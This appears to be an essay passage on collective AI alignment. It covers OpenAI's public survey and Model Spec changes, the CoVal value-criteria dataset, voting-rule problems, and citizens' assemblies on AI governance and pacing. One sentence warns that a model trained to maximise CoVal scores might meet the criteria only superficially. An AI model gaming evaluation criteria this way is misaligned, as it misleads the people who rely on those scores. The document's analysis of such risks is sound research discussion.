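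OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, for example that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read every response in a much larger survey.

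The company considered only preferences that were widely shared, and put the proposals through internal review. It was also less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the main decisions:

| What participants supported | Decision | Reason |
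|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI was already in favour, but wanted more research and safeguards |

The adopted change was small. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier wording already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that the rule applies to any politician, party or campaign. Under the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate. It may not write targeted persuasion, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, and neither users nor developers can override this ban.

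The survey could not capture OpenAI's reason for keeping that ban. Participants may see no harm in an assistant helping one user write a tailored letter, yet object to a system that writes ten million of them, and they can't express that objection by ranking responses to a single prompt. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on the assistant. These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as final, but OpenAI itself decided how much the missing considerations should count, and it did not ask participants about the final proposals.

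The deferred proposal came up again in October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to write erotica for verified adults (Fortune, 2025). The Model Spec published later that month still restricted erotica but said that OpenAI was exploring how to allow it. The survey was at most one influence on this, since the same passage says that many users and developers had supported the idea after the first Spec came out in May 2024.

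### CoVal: collecting people's reasons

Rankings show which response people preferred, but not why. The survey therefore also asked participants to rate six criteria for responses to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them write and rate their own. For a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted the assistant to cite evidence from real trials. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these answers into a public dataset.

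Language models filtered out vague, contradictory and irrelevant criteria, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including ones that conflict. To score a response, it adds up the following for every criterion that the response meets:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

It then divides the total by the highest achievable score. Because of the fourth root, a criterion's weight grows slowly with the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. If that person gives it a 10, it adds as much to the score as a criterion that 16 people gave an average of 5, so an unusual view can have a lot of influence if somebody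 writes it down.

CoVal-core is much shorter. A language-model process with human review rewords negative criteria as positive ones, merges those that repeat the same idea, and selects up to four mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

Suppose the 100 people in the carbon example rate two criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Each of the 51 | Each of the 49 | Average |
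|---|---|---|---|
| State a view | 8 | −4 | 2.12 |
| Present both sides without taking one | −2 | 10 | 3.88 |

In the full version, a response that states a view earns some credit, but less than a balanced one. The two criteria conflict, so the core version keeps only the one with the higher average rating. In this case it drops the majority's criterion, so stating a view earns nothing. The choice depends on comparing different people's ratings, but nobody can check whether one person's 8 means the same as another's.

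Hitzig and colleagues say that with real participants, the core version often reflects the biases of the group's dominant perspectives. A minority's concern can disappear even if nobody opposes it. If 10 of 100 people rate a criterion 10 and the rest rate it 0, its average is only 1, and four mildly popular criteria are enough to exclude it.

One of the published prompts is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version omits both and includes requests for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. A developer who saw only the core version would not know that participants had disagreed about religious content.

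Even the core criteria are not always clearly compatible. One criterion for responding to a parent who wants to talk to their child about "our beliefs on being gay" is a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another is affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which some religious parents would see as taking a side.

### How well the criteria predict preferences

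Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. For each of 140 prompts, they started with the response that the original participants had ranked highest. A language model rewrote this response once to meet more of the criteria and once to make it clearer and more helpful in general, without using the criteria. Participants then ranked the three versions.

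The response with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, for both versions of the dataset and for both old and new participants. The scores did better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, which was calculated with a form of Borda's rule that averages each response's position across participants. CoVal-full ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. Random guessing would get 50% on either measure.

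The two measures differ because participants disagreed. If every pair split 60 to 40, scores that always favoured the majority's choice would match the crowd's ranking perfectly but only 60% of individual judgements. The reported figures are roughly consistent with a typical majority of about two to one. An accuracy just over 60% is therefore better than it sounds, but any single score will often go against a particular person's preference.

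The test is weaker evidence about contested values, because all three responses were versions of one that the crowd already liked and probably took similar positions. The four responses in the original survey reflected different opinions. CoVal-full matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs of these responses, and CoVal-core for 58%, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, since the responses differed. But the original responses varied more in their scores, which should have made them easier to rank. The scores may work better for identifying an improved version of an answer than for choosing between answers that take different sides.

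This also limits what we can conclude from the finding that the full and core scores put the three responses in the same order for about 90% of pairs. Dropping most of the criteria made little difference here, but it could matter more when responses take opposing positions.

OpenAI has used CoVal to compare its models. Those in the GPT-5 family scored well above 50%, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic tool and warn against simply training a model to maximise them, because it might learn to meet the criteria only superficially or pick up the crowd's biases.

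### From written rules to behaviour

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, that staff from several departments approve the final text, and that public feedback is one influence among several. Changing the text does not change a model's behaviour by itself, because training can lag behind the text or teach the model something its developers did not intend.

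*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84%. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, one of the topics on which the public and OpenAI had disagreed. These models are now old, and OpenAI reports that its newer ones follow the Spec better, but it is hard to trace any change in behaviour back to a survey. Huang and colleagues could do so because they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

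The Spec has continued to change for other reasons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026 that clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises. The announcement does not mention a public survey.

Consultations can also inform policy or research without setting rules for a particular model, as New Jersey's survey of workers and the Community Alignment dataset did.

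Outsiders cannot easily tell whether public input of this kind affects what a company wants its models to do unless the company publishes its rules. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed no detailed specification for the models it reviewed from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

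## What authority a collective preference has

OpenAI adopted some of what its survey participants supported and rejected or deferred the rest, and nobody could require it to do otherwise. Whether that was acceptable depends on what authority a collective preference has, meaning how much reason it gives a developer and the people who lost the vote to accept the result.

The argument for letting the result decide has four premises:

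1. On contested values, no expert has an answer that binds everyone else.
2. The people whom an AI model affects have an equal claim to a say in how it behaves.
3. Their pairwise answers express that claim.
4. The rule that combines the answers treats the claims fairly.

If all four are true, the collective preference should set the shared default, which is what the model does unless a user asks for something different. This argument rests on fairness. Conitzer and colleagues also expect wide consultation to give more accurate answers to factual questions and make people more willing to accept the system, but accuracy requires a correct answer, and people can accept a system that treats them unfairly.

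### Experts, rights and safety limits

In *AI governance*, DemocracyNext defends the first premise, holding that experts, politicians, and the owners and staff of technology companies cannot answer such questions alone. In the carbon example, a researcher could measure how much an assistant's opinions shift its users' votes, but could not determine by measurement how large a shift is acceptable in return for a candid answer.

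A majority's preference does not by itself give it the right to decide. Suppose 90 out of 100 people wanted an AI assistant to reveal a neighbour's medical history to anyone who asked. The neighbour would object that the 90 had no right to vote on it, and a better way of counting the votes would not answer that objection. The same objection applies to a vote to remove safety limits that protect people outside the voting group, such as a ban on helping users build weapons.

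Someone still has to decide what the rights and limits are, and a developer that does so alone can call any unwelcome result unsafe. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests dividing the work. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study and discuss an issue, would decide what society values and how much risk it will bear. It would also set bounds in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they had kept to them. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent, needs expert knowledge and can involve information that is dangerous to share. This would separate setting the limits from applying them, though people would still disagree about what the limits should be.

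### Who is entitled to a say

Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects, including small children and animals, whom somebody else might have to represent. A person who never uses a chatbot is also affected if chatbots sway the voters in their town. A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem.

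People are also affected to different degrees, so giving everyone an equal say is not obviously fair. Participants in the Pittsburgh food project gave the charity's few employees nearly half the vote, presumably because they thought some people's judgements should count for more.

Whether organisers count preferences by country or globally can change the result. Suppose that 60% of the 300 million adults in one country want the assistant to state a view on carbon taxes, while 70% of the 100 million adults in another want a balanced summary. If organisers pool the two countries, stating a view wins by 210 million to 190 million, and the smaller country gets an assistant that most of its adults don't want.

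One remedy is to report results separately for each region, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes for a global consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The results might show that people in Western countries put more emphasis on individual privacy, and people in Africa and India more on development and control of their own data. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, made a related point to the AI Now Institute. A country with its own servers has still given up what Tang calls "the sovereignty of alignment" if its models reflect the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing.

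Tang and Green, in *Civic AI*, go further and question the need for one default. They want communities to run many small AI systems that they can inspect, correct and switch off. This suits a school or a care home. It helps a minority within the community less, because they may find a local majority harder to live with than a distant company. Communities also cannot each choose their own pace of AI development, since a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in every community. Tang and Green present their approach as an addition to work on aligning the most powerful models.

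Landemore accepts that a consultation run through AI companies' products would reach only part of humanity, possibly an unrepresentative part, and would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of voiding them. But the correction often took more than a century, and came because the people left out could organise and press for it. The history therefore supports starting with an imperfect consultation only if the people it misses have a realistic way to reopen the result.

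### Preferences or principles

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), reject the third premise. They argue that preferences fail to capture what people's values mean to them, and that the standard theory of rational choice gives no way to distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A sadist's choices, for example, can meet the theory's standard of consistency. Tan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

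This could change the answer in the carbon example. Many people like hearing a friend's political opinions but expect a teacher to keep theirs out of the classroom. Some of the 51 may enjoy a candid answer and still think an assistant used by a whole country should behave like the teacher. If the survey question is which answer they prefer, their responses will count as support for stating a view.

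Organisers could partly address this by asking which answer a public assistant ought to give, but better wording would still miss priorities that span many cases. Discussing the assistant's role doesn't end the disagreement either. In the cyclic group, 32 people thought a show of balance was less honest than an open opinion, and they would write different standards for an assistant than someone who had a teacher in mind. If people can't negotiate a shared standard, somebody has to combine the competing proposals, which brings back all the problems of voting rules.

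Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offer another alternative in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process and can be justified to the people the systems affect, even though those people disagree about what is valuable. They also argue that two familiar goals, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI system affects several parties.

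On this approach, the fact that 51 people out of 100 liked an assistant that states its view is a poor way to justify it to the other 49. A more promising principle is that an assistant serving the whole public should not take sides on questions that voters have to settle. The 51 could accept that, because they would want the same protection from an assistant that leaned the other way. Someone could still reply that an assistant that hides its leaning misleads people more than one that admits it. Both principles have serious reasons behind them, so the fair process may well end in a vote. People would then be voting on principles after hearing the other side's reasons, which gives the losers more than a tally of preferences does.

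Pairwise judgements remain useful on either approach because they can show where people reject a principle's results, and which of two principles people put first when the two conflict. They are stronger as evidence about people's claims than as a basis for settling those claims.

### Who chooses the rule

The fourth premise faces a problem because voting rules can disagree. In the carbon example, majority voting selects the answer that states a view, while Borda's rule and the proportional veto select the balanced summary. By Arrow's theorem, no method avoids every such difficulty, so somebody has to choose a rule. Putting that choice to a vote doesn't help much if people already know the ballots, because the 51 would vote for majority rule and the 49 for one of the others.

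The best reply is to choose the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, publish it and keep to it over many questions. Suppose the public splits 51% to 49% on each of 20 questions. If each split is independent of the others, a given person's chance of losing all 20 is less than one in a million, and majority rule looks like a fair way to take turns. If the same 49% lose every time, they have little reason to see it that way. The fairness of a rule therefore depends partly on whether the same people keep losing, which a single preference table can't show.

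A result also deserves more weight if it doesn't depend on the aggregation rule. All 100 people prefer the balanced summary to declining, so a developer would need a strong reason, such as a safety limit, to make its assistant decline. The choice between stating a view and giving the balanced summary depends on the rule, so the survey alone gives the developer much less reason to choose either one.

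### Advice, a duty to respond and binding decisions

Most public input on AI so far has been advice. Forty members of a 2025 citizens' assembly, whose report appears on the website of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, made 20 proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". Such advice is easy to arrange but also easy to ignore. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, complains that it funded ten teams and never grew close to the scale the company's reach could support. She also criticises Anthropic because a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts, even though the company had tested a constitution based on public input in 2023.

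A duty to respond would bind the developer more tightly, requiring it to publish the result, say what it will do and give reasons for anything it rejects. A developer that chose the balanced summary over the majority's preference could explain that 49% of people ranked stating a view last. Outsiders could then check whether it gave the same weight to a minority's objections when the majority's choice suited its business. OpenAI came close to this when it explained its decisions on the Model Spec, but it did so voluntarily. The weakness of such a duty is that the developer would still judge its own reasons.

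If a collective preference has binding authority, the developer has to comply with it. Democracy Without Borders describes a strong version once proposed by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, in which an assembly with members from all over the world would replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. This would remove the conflict of interest, but a board also has to respond to emergencies and judge technical evidence, the tasks Xiyue considers least suited to an assembly. Binding authority also makes every earlier flaw more serious. A biased sample or a badly chosen list of options does limited damage when the result is advice that the company can question. The evidence seems to support, at most, a duty for the developer to respond to a pairwise survey of volunteers.

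### Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts

Tang's main example of a citizens' assembly with real influence is from Taiwan, where fraudsters were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements and other content in online adverts. According to a speech in the public archive SayIt, the government texted 200,000 random numbers in 2024 to ask what to do. It then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people, who deliberated at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if the person proposing it convinced the other nine people at the table. Tang told the AI Now Institute that laws were drafted within two months of the assembly and had all passed two months later, and that deepfake adverts have since disappeared from Taiwan's social media.

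The legislature gave the assembly's advice binding force, which may be the most workable arrangement, since voters can remove legislators who follow bad advice. Tang's account of the results doesn't separate the assembly's effect from that of the laws, which the government might have proposed without it.

The rule that a proposal must convince the whole table favours proposals that nearly everyone can accept. If 51% of people support an idea and nobody changes their mind, the chance that nine randomly chosen tablemates all support it is about one in 430. Even with 90% support, the chance is 39%. The procedure suits a topic like scam adverts, which have few defenders. It would probably produce nothing on the carbon question unless discussion changed people's views a lot.

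### Assemblies on the pace of AI

Landemore's August 2026 plan has three tiers. First, AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people through products such as ChatGPT and Gemini and, within months, draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. A live online deliberation would then test and revise the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had urged a slower process held in person. Landemore would still prefer that but fears there may not be time.

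The finished document would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore concedes that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. She also reports that *The Economist* compared 25 leading AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent and narrowed the world's range of moral views. This is a serious problem for the first tier, where the models would do the summarising and the companies that own them would have an interest in the result.

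*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) argued for an assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. By then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for pacing the development of the most powerful models. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments keep racing mainly because they don't trust one another to slow down. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

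As an invented example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. A company then does better by slowing down if the chance that all the others will too is above one half. If each of seven rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all seven do is 48%, so the company races. If reliable monitoring raises each rival's chance to 95%, the chance that all seven do rises to 70%, and the company slows down without being forced.

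Outside evaluators could do some of the monitoring, and both companies have promised to admit them. But Landemore and Tang point out that a rival has little reason to trust evaluators that the companies bring in and that apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They therefore call for a witness that all sides find credible.

The argument fails if racing while others slow down is worth more than the shared slowdown, say 5 instead of 2. A company would then race even if it fully trusted its rivals to slow down, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump seems to see it that way. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether rivals believe that is partly a factual question about the danger,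 which an assembly has no special ability to answer.

The stag hunt also shows only that the witness must be independent, and an international inspectorate of experts could meet that requirement. The argument for choosing ordinary citizens is that someone has to decide how much risk is worth taking for faster progress, and this argument depends again on the first two premises. Tang doesn't want a uniform slowdown. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to areas known to be safe.

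### Linking local assemblies to the United Nations

The Citizens' Track, a campaign by several dozen organisations, has a more modest aim. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of international AI bodies to create "docking points", where they would consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. Funders would support community assemblies and the institutions that connect them to global meetings. Connected by Data adds in its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the first UN dialogue, in July 2026, should mandate public participation as a regular part of later ones.

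A docking point guarantees public input a hearing, which most of it does not get now, but does not require decision-makers to give reasons. The plan is also at an early stage. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. If organisations choose where to hold the assemblies, the results will over-represent places with active campaigners, and someone will have to decide how much weight to give each assembly's conclusions.

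### Critics of citizens' assemblies

Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, objects that Landemore's proposal to replace elected politicians with randomly chosen citizens would disempower ordinary people as surely as it would the politicians. He is criticising her general theory of government, but the worry also applies to AI. A global assembly of 1,000 people would give each of the world's eight billion inhabitants a one in eight million chance of a seat. Everyone's chance would be equal, but nearly everyone would have no further part in the decision and could not vote out the people making it. The objection is much stronger against an assembly with binding powers than against one that advises a legislature.

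The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should also study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unions, parties and campaign groups are less representative than a random sample, but they can notice that a company has dropped its promise two years after an assembly ends, and protest. Enforcing a duty to respond probably requires such groups.

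### Do people want a say?

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Billionaires are also an easy alternative to reject, so preferring the public to them doesn't show that people would choose a citizens' assembly over Congress or a regulator.

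Other polls show discontent with how AI is developing, which is a different matter. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites majorities for immediate federal regulation (57%) and for pausing AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place (63%). Austin takes these figures as support for more democratic governance, but an elected government could meet both demands without consulting the public further.

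The voters in the poll that Gold describes also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Many people may think the public should decide but not want to spend even ten minutes taking part. If so, the few who do take part will have a great deal of influence, which makes how organisers choose them more important.
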